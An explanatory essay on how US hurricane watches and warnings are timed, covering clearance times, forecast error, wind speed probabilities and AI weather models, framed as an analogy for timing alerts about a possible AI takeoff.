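# Hurricane watches and warnings: the tradeoff between lead time and certainty, and what it implies for timing AI takeoff alerts

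## What a hurricane watch and a hurricane warning mean

US government forecasters issue two kinds of alert when a hurricane may strike land. A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them there. Forecasters issue the watch about 48 hours before the wind grows too strong for people to prepare outdoors, and the warning about 36 hours before. They lengthened both lead times (the time between an alert and the arrival of the hazard) by 12 hours in 2010. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami, the part of the National Weather Service that forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, issues the alerts for the coast.

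### Storm categories

A tropical cyclone is a storm that forms over tropical or subtropical water, with organised thunderstorms and winds that circle a well-defined centre. Forecasters grade these storms by maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average at a height of 10 metres. The grades below and the official definitions of the alerts come from the National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Names and Definitions* (2025).

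| Storm | Maximum sustained wind | Typical wind damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical depression | 38 mph or less | Not graded |
| Tropical storm | 39–73 mph | Not graded; the storm gets a name |
| Category 1 hurricane | 74–95 mph | Well-built houses may lose shingles, siding and gutters |
| Category 2 hurricane | 96–110 mph | Major roof damage; near-total loss of power |
| Category 3 hurricane | 111–129 mph | Well-built houses may lose roof decking and gable ends |
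| Category 4 hurricane | 130–156 mph | Well-built houses may lose most of the roof and some outer walls |
| Category 5 hurricane | More than 156 mph | Destruction of a high percentage of frame houses |

Damage rises roughly fourfold with each category, and forecasters call storms of Category 3 and above major hurricanes. But a hurricane warning has the same name and the same 36-hour lead time whether the storm is a Category 1 or a Category 5.

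### The wording and the clock

A hurricane watch means that sustained winds of 74 mph or more are possible in the area, while a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them somewhere in it. Tropical storm watches and warnings work the same way for winds of 39 to 73 mph, with a watch meaning they are possible within 48 hours and a warning meaning they are expected within 36 hours.

Hurricane watches and warnings are about hurricane winds, but they are timed to the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, the weaker 39-to-73-mph winds that reach a place first. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Tropical Cyclone Graphical Product Descriptions* explains that this arrival is the deadline for preparing, because putting up shutters or driving a crowded evacuation route usually becomes too difficult or dangerous once those winds begin. Landfall, when the storm's centre crosses the coast,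 comes later, often by many hours. If the winds reach 120 miles ahead of the centre and the storm moves at 10 mph, they arrive 12 hours before it does. A family that plans around the landfall time on the television news would then have 12 fewer hours to prepare than it expected. A training exercise for local officials on the weather-education site MetEd also advises paying less attention to the eye and more to the 40-mph winds, and finishing the evacuation before they come.

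That arrival time is a forecast, and a storm can speed up or grow, so NHC publishes two versions of it for each place. There is no more than a 10% chance that the winds will start before the "earliest reasonable" time, which suits people with little tolerance for risk. The winds are as likely to start before the "most likely" time as after it, so someone who plans to finish preparing right at that time has an even chance of still being at work when they arrive.

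The words "somewhere within" also matter, because forecasters cannot tell a day and a half ahead exactly where the centre will cross the coast. The strongest winds blow close to the centre, so the warning area has to include more coast than the hurricane winds will reach. A household that gets gusts of only 50 mph during a hurricane warning may feel misled, but the warning was correct if hurricane winds struck another town in the same area. Evacuation orders also cover far more ground than the worst damage. Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), said in an interview on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that, historically, less than 25% of the areas under evacuation orders get the devastating damage.

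The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Center Products* (2024) sets rules for moving between alerts. A watch should come before a warning whenever possible, and it stays in effect until a warning replaces it or the threat has passed. A hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning can cover the same stretch of coast at once, which makes sense when forecasters are confident of tropical storm winds but not of hurricane winds. Forecasters may replace a hurricane warning with a watch or a tropical storm warning, but only when they are highly certain that they will not have to reissue the hurricane warning.

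### Storm surge alerts

Storm surge, the abnormal rise in sea level that a storm brings, has its own watch and warning because wind and water threaten different places. The surge can reach well inland. A storm surge watch means that life-threatening flooding from the surge is possible, generally within 48 hours. A storm surge warning means that there is a danger of such flooding, generally within 36 hours.

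Forecasters time storm surge alerts by when they expect the flooding, but they may issue an alert earlier if tropical-storm-force winds will arrive well before the water and shorten the time for leaving. They may also include places that should stay dry but that floodwater could cut off. Surge alerts cover the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and in 2026 the National Hurricane Center added the main Hawaiian Islands.

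### Who issues what

NHC issues wind alerts for the coast, and the Central Pacific Hurricane Center issues them for Hawaii. The National Weather Service's local forecast offices, each covering a group of counties, decide on wind alerts inland. NHC and the local offices decide together on surge alerts for the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. To keep local and national alerts consistent, a local office may change its wind or surge alerts only when NHC issues a new advisory, according to the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Tropical Cyclone Products* (2023).

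State and local officials, not forecasters, order evacuations, and states divide that power differently. In South Carolina only the governor can order an evacuation, and the order has the force of law, according to Horry County's *Evacuations*. North Carolina's governor has the same authority but has historically let local leaders decide, according to The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls*. In Florida the governor can compel an evacuation, and the Florida Attorney General has described an executive order that let local governments do so when the governor had not acted. A hurricane warning and an evacuation order are therefore separate decisions, and a place can have either without the other.

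### The advisory cycle

Once a tropical cyclone exists, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a public advisory every six hours, at 5 am, 11 am, 5 pm and 11 pm Eastern Daylight Time. It can start earlier for a disturbance that threatens land but has not yet become a tropical cyclone. Each advisory gives the storm's position, strength and movement, lists every coastal alert in force with the latest changes at the top, and describes the forecast and the hazards on land. A separate discussion gives the forecasters' reasoning and often their confidence in it, as its *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions* explains.

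When a coastal watch or warning is in force, NHC issues extra advisories between the full ones, so that a new one appears every three hours. When the storm is near the coast and land-based radar can easily follow its centre, NHC adds position updates in the hours between. It can issue a special advisory at any time if the storm or the alerts change significantly. Since 2024, forecasters have been able to issue a new US watch or warning in one of the extra three-hourly advisories, without waiting for the next full forecast.

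### From five days out to landfall

In this invented example, a hurricane approaches South Carolina at a steady 10 mph, with tropical-storm-force winds reaching 120 miles ahead of its centre, and the forecasts are all correct. The winds will reach the coast at 5 am on Friday and the centre at 5 pm. The evacuation takes 36 hours and has to end when the winds arrive, so it must begin at 5 pm on Wednesday. The state's steps below follow the South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *Evacuation Decision and Response Timeline* (2025), whose times are counted back from the start of an evacuation.

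**Sunday, 5 pm, five days before landfall.** NHC is publishing advisories every six hours, with a map of the storm's probable track called the forecast cone, but it has not yet issued a watch. The state has already started work. 72 hours before the evacuation, the governor declares a state of emergency and activates the National Guard, and state officials ask coastal counties how many people will need transport. Meaux's *Evacuation ABC's* reports that Texas starts about as early, with officials holding statewide calls from 120 hours ahead to work out which part of the coast is in danger. At this stage, a household only needs to know its evacuation zone and have a plan.

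On Monday morning, the governor decides whether to run buses for people who cannot drive out. That evening, the governor decides whether to order a medical evacuation, for which the state has to line up ambulances. Counties confirm their shelters and help decide which zones to evacuate. At 5 pm on Tuesday, 60 hours before the winds arrive, the governor decides whether to evacuate the general population and signs the order.

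NHC issues the hurricane watch at 5 am on Wednesday, 48 hours before the winds, probably along with a storm surge watch. Advisories now come every three hours. The National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* advises, roughly, that the household prepare the house and review its evacuation plan. Preparing the house means boarding up windows and bringing loose items indoors. The governor decides whether to reverse inbound highway lanes, and announces the evacuation around midday. Counties have to be careful about the order in which they shut things down. The MetEd exercise cautions officials against closing schools too soon, because adults prepare faster when someone else is watching the children.

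At 5 pm on Wednesday, 36 hours before the winds arrive, a hurricane warning replaces the watch. The evacuation begins, shelters open and police take over the main junctions. People in the evacuation zones leave, and everyone else finishes preparing. The official advice is a little muddled. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* says the 36 hours give people time to complete their preparations, but its next sentence says all preparations should be complete. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office's *What To do When a Hurricane is Coming* is more useful. For the period 18 to 36 hours before the hurricane arrives, it recommends covering the windows, bringing in the patio furniture, anchoring the propane tanks and cutting back trees close to the house.

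**The winds arrive at 5 am on Friday.** The state's buses stopped two hours ago, and the roads should be empty. Anyone still at home stays there, away from the windows, with the shutters closed. If the storm is a major hurricane, the local forecast office can also issue an extreme wind warning, which means that sustained winds of 115 mph or more are expected within the hour and that people should shelter immediately in the interior of a well-built structure. The centre crosses the coast at 5 pm, 60 hours after the watch.

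In this example the governor signs the evacuation order 12 hours before the hurricane watch is issued. The order would coincide with the watch if the evacuation took only 24 hours, and would have to come a full day before it if the evacuation took 48. South Carolina's planners allow for all of these cases, and for a compressed schedule when a storm leaves less time. The watch therefore gives households time to put up shutters, but it can come too late for a large evacuation, so officials work from the forecast instead. Jefferson County, Texas, needs 32 to 36 hours to evacuate, Meaux reported, and its officials count back that far from the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds. The software described in FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) does the same calculation for emergency managers across the country, combining NHC's wind forecast with each area's clearance time, the hours needed to move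 everyone who must leave to safety.

Deciding so early means relying on a vaguer forecast. Fugate said in the Hawaiʻi Public Radio interview, "If we wait until we have certainty, it will be too late."

### AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. As with a hurricane, people who waited to be sure it was coming could have too little time to prepare. Anyone issuing alerts that a takeoff was possible or expected would have to decide how early to issue them while the evidence was still weak, as forecasters and governors do for hurricanes every summer.

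## How far ahead to warn: preparation time against forecast error

A hurricane alert has to go out early enough for people to finish preparing, and late enough for forecasters to have a fair idea of where the storm is going. The time people need depends on roads, population and how quickly they react. Forecast error grows with lead time, which limits how far ahead forecasters can usefully warn. When they are less sure of the track, they have to alert more coast, and the storm will miss most of it.

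### Clearance times

Evacuation is usually the slowest part of preparing. Florida's planners measure clearance time from the evacuation order until the last vehicle reaches safety, according to the Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program's *Clearance Time Scenarios*. This includes the time people spend securing their homes, packing, driving and sitting in traffic. Some people may not have reached their destinations when it ends. For people leaving the county, it ends when the last of them crosses the county line, even if they are stuck in traffic on the other side.

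The answer also depends on who planners assume will leave. Florida's worst-case scenarios assume that everyone in the evacuation zones leaves, along with everyone in a mobile home further inland, that departures are spread over 12 hours, and that no inbound lanes are reversed.

In Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, more than half a million people live in zones that would have to evacuate for a Category 3 hurricane. County transport planners projected a clearance time of 24 hours for that evacuation in Hillsborough TPO's *Storm Evacuation Forecast & Shelter-in-Place Scenarios Study* (2022). Savannah's chief hurricane planner, Clayton Scott, gave a figure of 30 hours in CBS News' *Hurricane Warnings to Come Earlier* (2010). In the Florida Keys, a chain of islands with one main road out, state law limits how long the evacuation of residents may take. The table compares these with the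 Texas and South Carolina figures from the previous section.

| Place | Clearance time | Margin within a 36-hour warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County, Florida (Category 3) | 24 hours | 12 hours to spare |
| Florida Keys (legal limit for residents) | 24.5 hours | 11.5 hours to spare |
| Savannah and Chatham County, Georgia | 30 hours | 6 hours to spare |
| Jefferson County, Texas | 32–36 hours | 0–4 hours to spare |
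| South Carolina (longest case in the state's timeline) | 48 hours | 12 hours short |

Only South Carolina's longest case exceeds 36 hours, and it would take all 48 hours of a hurricane watch. But officials also need time before the evacuation starts. If they allowed a full day for that, as South Carolina does, they would have to decide on even Savannah's 30-hour evacuation 54 hours before the winds arrived, six hours before the watch.

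The evacuation limit in the Keys is partly a decision about housing, because more homes put more cars on the same road. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that the legislature voted that year to raise the limit from 24 hours to 24.5, and told the state to work out how many more building permits the extra half hour would allow, up to 900 over at least ten years. Keys Last Stand, a local group that campaigns against overdevelopment, objects that the limit covers only part of the evacuation. Visitors, people in mobile homes and people who live on boats start leaving 48 hours ahead, and the group's *State's Hurricane Model Update* (2023) argues that a storm that strengthens quickly may not allow that long.

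In Hillsborough's simulations, neither adding lanes at congested junctions nor letting cars drive on the interstate's hard shoulder reduced the clearance time. With the shoulder open, drivers who would have used local roads moved to the interstate and filled it. The evacuation was shorter when people responded to the order within six hours instead of twelve, so a county can gain some of the benefit of an earlier warning if its residents act faster on the one they get. Hillsborough TPO understated the county's margin because it gave the lead time of a hurricane warning as 24 hours, which had been out of date since 2010.

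### How fast forecasts get worse

NHC forecasts a storm's position and strength for eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff compare each forecast with where the centre went and how strong the winds were. The Atlantic results below come from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.

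| Hours ahead | Mean track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | Mean track error, 2020–24 | Mean intensity error, 2025 (knots) | Mean intensity error, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 23 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 33 | 34 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| 36 | 43 | 46 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 53 | 59 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 68 | 74 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| 72 | 85 | 90 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| 96 | 111 | 129 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| 120 | 162 | 185 | 20.4 | 13.6 |

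In the 2020–24 averages, track error grows by about one nautical mile for each extra hour of lead time over the first two days, and more than twice as fast between the fourth and fifth days.

Suppose a hurricane is heading directly toward a straight coast, and forecasters add a margin equal to the average 2025 track error on each side of the stretch where they expect hurricane winds. The two margins together add 65 nautical miles of coast at 24 hours, 86 at 36 hours, 107 at 48 hours and 170 at 72 hours. Doubling the lead time of a warning from 36 to 72 hours would therefore roughly double the extra coast under warning. This is only a rough guide, since some of the error is in the storm's timing, not its direction. A margin based on the average would also be too small for the few very bad forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023.

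The average track error slightly overstates the error for the storms that matter most, though. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in force, probably because reconnaissance aircraft were sending back measurements from inside those storms. Strong storms also tend to have smaller track errors than weak ones.

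A low average can also mean that the year's storms were easy to forecast. To allow for that, NHC compares its own error with that of CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses only the behaviour of past storms and the present storm's recent motion:

skill = 100 × (CLIPER5 error − NHC error) ÷ CLIPER5 error

In 2025, NHC's 48-hour track forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 190.6 for CLIPER5, which gives a skill of 72%. That is close to the record, so the good results in 2025 were not just due to storms that were easy to forecast. Over the past two decades or so, NHC's track errors have fallen by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead and by 60–70% for forecasts four and five days ahead.

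### The 2010 change

Until 2010, forecasters issued watches 36 hours ahead and warnings 24 hours ahead. On 5 January that year, the National Weather Service announced in *Change to Issuance Criteria for Tropical Cyclone Watches and Warnings* (2010) that both would come 12 hours earlier, starting on 15 May in the eastern Pacific and 1 June in the Atlantic. CBS News called this the biggest change to the warning system in decades.

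In *NHC Issuance Criteria Changes for Tropical Cyclone Watches/Warnings*, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) explained that communities needed more time because the coastal population was growing, and that average track errors had halved in 15 years. Forecasters could have kept the old lead times and alerted less coast, but they chose to use some of the improvement to warn people earlier. James Franklin, then NHC's chief hurricane specialist, told CBS News that "there's been enough of an improvement now that we can feel comfortable increasing it."

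Forecasters at NHC and some local officials said the change probably wouldn't affect how officials ordered evacuations. Scott said watches and warnings were great for public perception but not very important to emergency managers, who were already following the storm. Savannah was prepared to order people out whether or not there was a warning. Forecasters also acknowledged that they still struggled to predict a storm's strength and that improving those predictions would take years more work.

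Other officials wanted all the notice they could get. New Orleans's emergency preparedness director, Jerry Sneed, said more notice made the city's very difficult evacuation easier. Irene Toner, who ran emergency management in the Keys, was more worried about residents who refused to leave because they had never been through a bad storm. Franklin thought an earlier federal warning could help, because it would back up local officials when they asked residents to leave.

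The clearance times support Franklin's argument. Savannah needs 30 hours to evacuate, so under the old 24-hour warning it would have had to start six hours before any hurricane warning was issued. The 36-hour warning now comes six hours before the evacuation has to start, so the mayor and the forecasters can give people the same message at the same time. The old warning fell even further short in Jefferson County, Texas, where an evacuation takes 32 to 36 hours, 8 to 12 hours more than that warning gave. The new warning is just long enough.

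### Why the lead times are still 48 and 36 hours

Track forecasts have kept improving since 2010, but the standard lead times haven't changed. The reasoning NHC used in 2010 could perhaps justify adding another 12 hours.

A 60-hour watch might add little. Officials with long clearance times already work from the forecast, as Scott did in 2010 and as South Carolina's planners do now, so the earlier watch would mostly benefit households, few of which need two and a half days to board up the windows and pack the car. Earlier alerts would also burden people outside the storm's path, because the forecasts behind them would be less accurate. Based on 2020–24 averages, issuing both alerts 12 hours earlier would raise the typical track error from 46 to 59 nautical miles for warnings and from 59 to 74 for watches.

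NHC has meanwhile extended the forecasts that officials use. It lengthened its outlook for new storms from five days to seven in 2023. In 2024 it began forecasting the size of a storm's wind field four and five days ahead, which helps emergency managers estimate when tropical-storm-force winds will arrive. This gives planners more time without putting more of the public under alert. The division of labour looks sensible, since planners can act on a vague forecast in ways that cost little, such as putting bus drivers on standby. These are inferences from what NHC and local officials do, not NHC's stated reasons for keeping the lead times as they are.

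### What AI weather models have changed

Traditional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and once trained they can produce a forecast in a minute or less. NHC began using AI models in late June 2025. Dan Brown, the head of its operations division, told the news agency AFP that in 2026 NHC added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combinations of models that guide its forecasts (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

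DeepMind's model did well in its first season. The figures below cover only Atlantic forecasts that NHC and all the compared models made at the same times, so NHC's numbers differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Hours ahead | NHC's mean track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | DeepMind's mean track error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31 | 26 |
| 36 | 42 | 35 |
| 48 | 49 | 41 |
| 60 | 62 | 51 |
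| 72 | 81 | 67 |
| 96 | 114 | 112 |
| 120 | 169 | 173 |

DeepMind's 48-hour forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's 36-hour ones, and its 60-hour forecasts nearly matched NHC's 48-hour ones. The model therefore gave roughly 12 extra hours at the lead times that matter for watches and warnings, the same amount NHC added to them in 2010. At five days, it had no advantage in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific its average error was 87 nautical miles against NHC's 112.

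Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a larger gain, from a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and it gained more than a day on average for track, strength and wind structure. DeepMind describes this as about a decade of normal progress. The gain over the official forecast is smaller, because the comparison was with other models, and NHC's forecasters usually do better than any of the traditional models by combining them. Researchers outside the company, Chalumeau and Renard (2026), found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model predicted location better than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated.

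DeepMind's model has done even better in the 2026 season. Through 6 September, its track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat NHC's by up to 30% at five days, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as NHC's. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model indicated that a tropical cyclone could develop. Isaias struck the southeastern United States as a major hurricane in October, and Brown told AFP that the AI models did "quite well" on its track.

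NHC advises people to follow its official forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says this forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model over many storms. He has good evidence on consistency, but NHC's 2025 figures no longer support him on track accuracy.

Alerts need consistent forecasts. A model that shifts its track 80 miles east and then back six hours later may have a small average error, but a town that gets a watch, loses it and gets it back will be frustrated. Brown warned that a single model's forecast of track or strength can swing widely from one run to the next, eNCA reported. NHC's specialists change their forecast gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy for the sake of consistency. When Hurricane Lowell sideswiped the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, DeepMind had the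 lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. Franklin judged that the official forecast found the right track sooner.

DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, so that forecasters can see rare but dangerous outcomes. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports small, consistent improvements in track and strength forecasts from DeepMind's newer model, but the model's scenarios for strength and storm size were generally too similar to one another, more so than its predecessor's. A hurricane watch is about what is possible, so forecasters need a realistic range of scenarios as well as a good central forecast. If they relied too heavily on scenarios that varied too little, they could leave a threatened town out of the watch.

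### Rapid intensification

Even with a perfect track forecast, people wouldn't know how strong the storm would be when it reached them. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots, about 35 mph, in 24 hours. At that rate, a tropical storm with 65 mph winds would become a Category 2 hurricane in a day.

In October 2023, Hurricane Otis strengthened from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane in about a day and then struck Acapulco, Mexico. Forecasters knew a storm was approaching that coast, but a day before it hit, they did not expect anything like a Category 5, so people had very little notice of how strong it would be. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in June 2025, when NHC underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

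A hypothetical case in Hillsborough County shows how this reduces the lead time. The county's evacuation zones correspond roughly to hurricane categories. Suppose forecasters predict the storm's track exactly but expect an 80 mph Category 1 hurricane, so the county evacuates only its lowest zone. In the last 24 hours before the winds arrive, the storm strengthens to 115 mph (Category 3), which means the next two zones should have been evacuated too. Clearing the county for a Category 3 takes 24 hours, so officials would have had to order those people out when the strengthening began, before anyone could be sure of it. If they waited 12 hours to see whether it continued, they would have only half the time they needed.

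Forecasts of storm strength have improved much more slowly than forecasts of track. Cangialosi and colleagues describe only a modest fall in Atlantic intensity errors over the past couple of decades. In 2025, the average Atlantic error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, against a goal of 10, and errors from 60 hours onwards were 40–50% above the average for the previous five years. The storms were unusually hard to forecast, with 23 episodes of rapid intensification, and a simple baseline model did even worse relative to its own past record. In the eastern Pacific, NHC set accuracy records at 48 and 72 hours that same year, despite Erick.

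AI models have not solved this problem either, and some have made it worse. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, note that AI models tend to underestimate storm strength dramatically even when they get the track right. The European centre's AI model smooths away the strongest winds because its grid squares are too large to capture a hurricane's inner core, as ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* explains. Allen and colleagues added a second model that learns the first one's typical errors and corrects them. Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built the whole correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the AI model's intensity error to about a third, Local 10 reported, though so far it works only on single forecasts, not on the ensembles that forecasters find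 more useful.

DeepMind's model forecasts strength much better despite using a similarly coarse grid, and its developers don't fully understand why. It was useful for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, when the AI models' forecasts of track and strength settled early. DeepMind says its model helped NHC forecast the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica. Hogsett agreed that the guidance was very valuable but cautioned against judging a model by one storm, since traditional models did better on others. Over 2023–25, NHC's forecasters correctly forecast more cases of rapid intensification than any model available to them in real time, though they still tended to forecast too little strengthening in the eastern Pacific.

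## How likely "possible" and "expected" are in numbers

A town is either under a hurricane warning or it isn't, and every new warning sets off an emergency alert on people's phones, as Berg (2026) explains in *From Uncertainty to Warnings*. But the forecast behind the warning is a probability, usually lower for any one town than the word "expected" suggests. From 2000 to 2006, only about a quarter of the coast under a hurricane warning got hurricane winds.

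### From 1,000 storms to one percentage

NHC has published probabilities for individual places since 1983. At first they gave only the chance that a storm's centre would pass close by, regardless of the storm's strength or size, according to Mainelli, Knabb and colleagues in *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities and Their Relationships with Coastal Watches*. Hurricane Charley in 2004 was one of the storms that exposed this weakness. In 2006 NHC switched to wind speed probabilities, which give the computed chance that a place will have winds above 39, 58 or 74 mph within a set time, up to five days ahead.

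Brown (2018) sets out the method in *Wind Speed Probability Products*. It has four steps:

1. Forecasters make the official forecast of the storm's track and strength.
2. A computer creates 1,000 alternative versions of the storm by adding errors to that forecast. It draws them at random from the errors in NHC's own forecasts over the past five years, and allows for how much the weather models disagree about the track.
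3. The computer gives each version a plausible size and weakens the versions that cross land.
4. For each place, it counts the versions that bring winds above the chosen speed.

In one of Brown's examples, 370 of the 1,000 versions bring tropical-storm-force winds to Nantucket, Massachusetts, so the chance there is 37%. The model also keeps the errors within each version consistent over time, because a storm that is 40 miles too far east after 24 hours will probably still be too far east after 36.

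In a smaller, invented example, a hurricane is heading straight for a coast with a town every 50 miles, and its hurricane-force winds reach 25 miles to each side of the centre. The example uses ten versions of the storm instead of 1,000, which makes the counting easier to follow. Five cross the coast 5, 20, 35, 55 and 85 miles to the left of the forecast point, and the other five cross at the same distances to the right.

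| Town | Versions that bring hurricane winds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the forecast point | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 50 miles to either side | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 100 miles to either side | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 150 miles to either side | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The town at the forecast point is in more danger than any other, but it will probably escape the hurricane winds. The probabilities also depend heavily on the storm's size and strength. If the hurricane winds reached 75 miles to each side, eight of the ten versions would hit the middle town. If each version had an even chance of weakening to a tropical storm before landfall, every probability in the table would halve. Mainelli and colleagues found that in real cases, the chance of hurricane winds along a coast under a watch was usually much greater for a large, major hurricane than for a smaller, weaker one.

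Early on 26 August 2012, as Tropical Storm Isaac approached the Gulf coast, the model gave Pensacola, Florida, an 80% chance of tropical-storm-force winds within five days but only a 19% chance of hurricane winds. Panama City, Mobile, Gulfport and Buras, Louisiana, had a 10–16% chance of hurricane winds, so no town stood out as the likely target. The forecast also broke the chances down by time, which helps officials plan. Tropical-storm-force winds had a 10% chance of starting in Pensacola between 24 and 36 hours ahead, and a 32% chance of starting in the 12 hours after that.

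The probabilities might have helped with Hurricane Charley. The forecast track led to Tampa Bay, but the hurricane turned and struck the Port Charlotte area, further south. Brown shows that the chance of hurricane winds was about 30% at both places, so an official in Port Charlotte who looked at that figure instead of the track would have seen that the town was in about as much danger as Tampa.

All this depends on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Santos, DeMaria and colleagues, in *The Determination of Optimal Thresholds of Tropical Cyclone Incremental Wind Speed Probabilities*, checked 401 forecasts from 2004 to 2008 against the winds at 343 points on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts. Tropical-storm-force winds came about as often as the model predicted. Hurricane winds came somewhat more often than predicted, perhaps because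 those seasons had an unusual number of very large hurricanes, including Katrina and Ike, while the model assumed that storms would return to an average size after about a day.

### The probabilities behind past alerts

Forecasters had no numerical threshold for watches and warnings in those years. They judged how wrong the forecast might be and chose the alert area accordingly. In 2008, Mainelli and colleagues worked out what probabilities those judgements corresponded to.

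In US alerts from 2000 to 2006, the average hurricane watch covered 489 miles of coast over the life of a storm, and the average warning covered 417 miles. About 20% of the points under a watch got hurricane winds, as did about 25% of the points under a warning. Both percentages work out to roughly 100 miles of coast with hurricane winds per storm.

For 15 storms from 2004 to 2006, they then looked up what the five-day probability of hurricane winds was when forecasters first issued each alert.

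| Places | Average probability, watch | Average probability, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Places that went on to get hurricane winds | 23% | 32% |
| All places in the alert area | 14% | 17% |
| Places at the ends of the alert area | 10% | 11% |

A typical place under a new hurricane warning had about a one in six chance of hurricane winds, compared with one in seven under a new watch. Hurricane winds were therefore only slightly more likely when a warning called them "expected" than when a watch called them "possible", and the alerts differed mainly in how soon the storm would arrive. Forecasters tended to end the alert area where the chance had fallen to about 10%, though no rule required it. Even in the places that went on to get hurricane winds, the average probability was below 45% for every storm.

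These alerts followed the pre-2010 rules, which set lead times of 36 hours for a watch and 24 for a warning. Actual lead times before landfall were longer. For the 2004–06 storms, the watch came an average of 50 hours before the centre reached land, and the warning 32 hours before. For 2000–06, the averages were 50 and 34 hours. Forecasters were often already timing the alerts to the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds.

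The hit rates of 20% and 25% are only a rough guide to today's alerts. Forecasters now issue alerts 12 hours earlier, which would tend to lower the rates, but track forecasts have improved a great deal, which would tend to raise them.

### Right for the area, wrong for most towns

Suppose forecasters in the ten-version example warn every town with at least a 10% chance of hurricane winds. They would warn five towns, the one at the forecast point and two on each side. Each of the ten versions brings hurricane winds to exactly one of the five, so the warning is certain to be correct for the area and a false alarm for four of the towns.

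Forecasters could warn only the middle three towns, which would spare two towns from preparing. But in two of the ten versions, the hurricane would hit a town that had no warning.

Berg, who coordinates NHC's warnings, tells emergency managers to treat watches and warnings as ways of communicating risk, not as explicit forecasts. He defines risk as probability times consequence times vulnerability, so a small chance of a disaster can justify an alert. He explains the two alerts with a bowling alley where the pins are cities on the Gulf coast. Before the bowler throws the ball, every pin it might knock over is under a "Pin Fall Watch". As the ball rolls, some of those pins move to a warning, and the others stay under the watch because the ball could still reach them.

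When a storm moves parallel to the shore, the warning can be wrong for the whole area. Suppose the forecast track stays 50 miles offshore, with the same ten errors and hurricane winds again reaching 25 miles from the centre. Only three of the ten versions bring hurricane winds ashore. A 30% chance is easily enough to justify a warning, which has to cover a long stretch of coast because the storm is moving along it. But in seven cases out of ten, nobody there would get hurricane winds, though Berg points out that the risk was still real.

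### Why the threshold falls further ahead

A probability that would cause little concern for tomorrow can be alarming for four days from now. Track errors grow with lead time, so the possible versions of the storm spread over more coast and fewer of them hit each town, including the one the hurricane eventually hits.

Forecast errors are roughly twice as large at 72 hours ahead as at 36. If the errors in the example are doubled, the ten versions cross the coast 10, 40, 70, 110 and 170 miles to each side of the forecast point, and no town has more than a 20% chance of hurricane winds.

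| Threshold for an alert | Original errors: towns alerted | Original errors: storms that hit an alerted town | Doubled errors: towns alerted | Doubled errors: storms that hit an alerted town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 | 10 of 10 |

With forecast errors doubled, a forecaster who required a 40% chance before alerting a town would never alert any. To catch at least eight storms in ten, the forecaster would have to lower the threshold from 20% to 10% and alert seven towns instead of three.

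The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities* includes thresholds from the Miami forecast office that fall in this way. Each applies to the chance that the winds will occur during one 12-hour period.

| Hours ahead (approximate) | Threshold for tropical-storm-force winds | Threshold for hurricane winds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 45% | 25% |
| 12–24 | 35% | 20% |
| 24–36 | 30% | 15% |
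| 36–48 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 48–60 | 22.5% | 10% |
| 60–72 | 20% | 8% |
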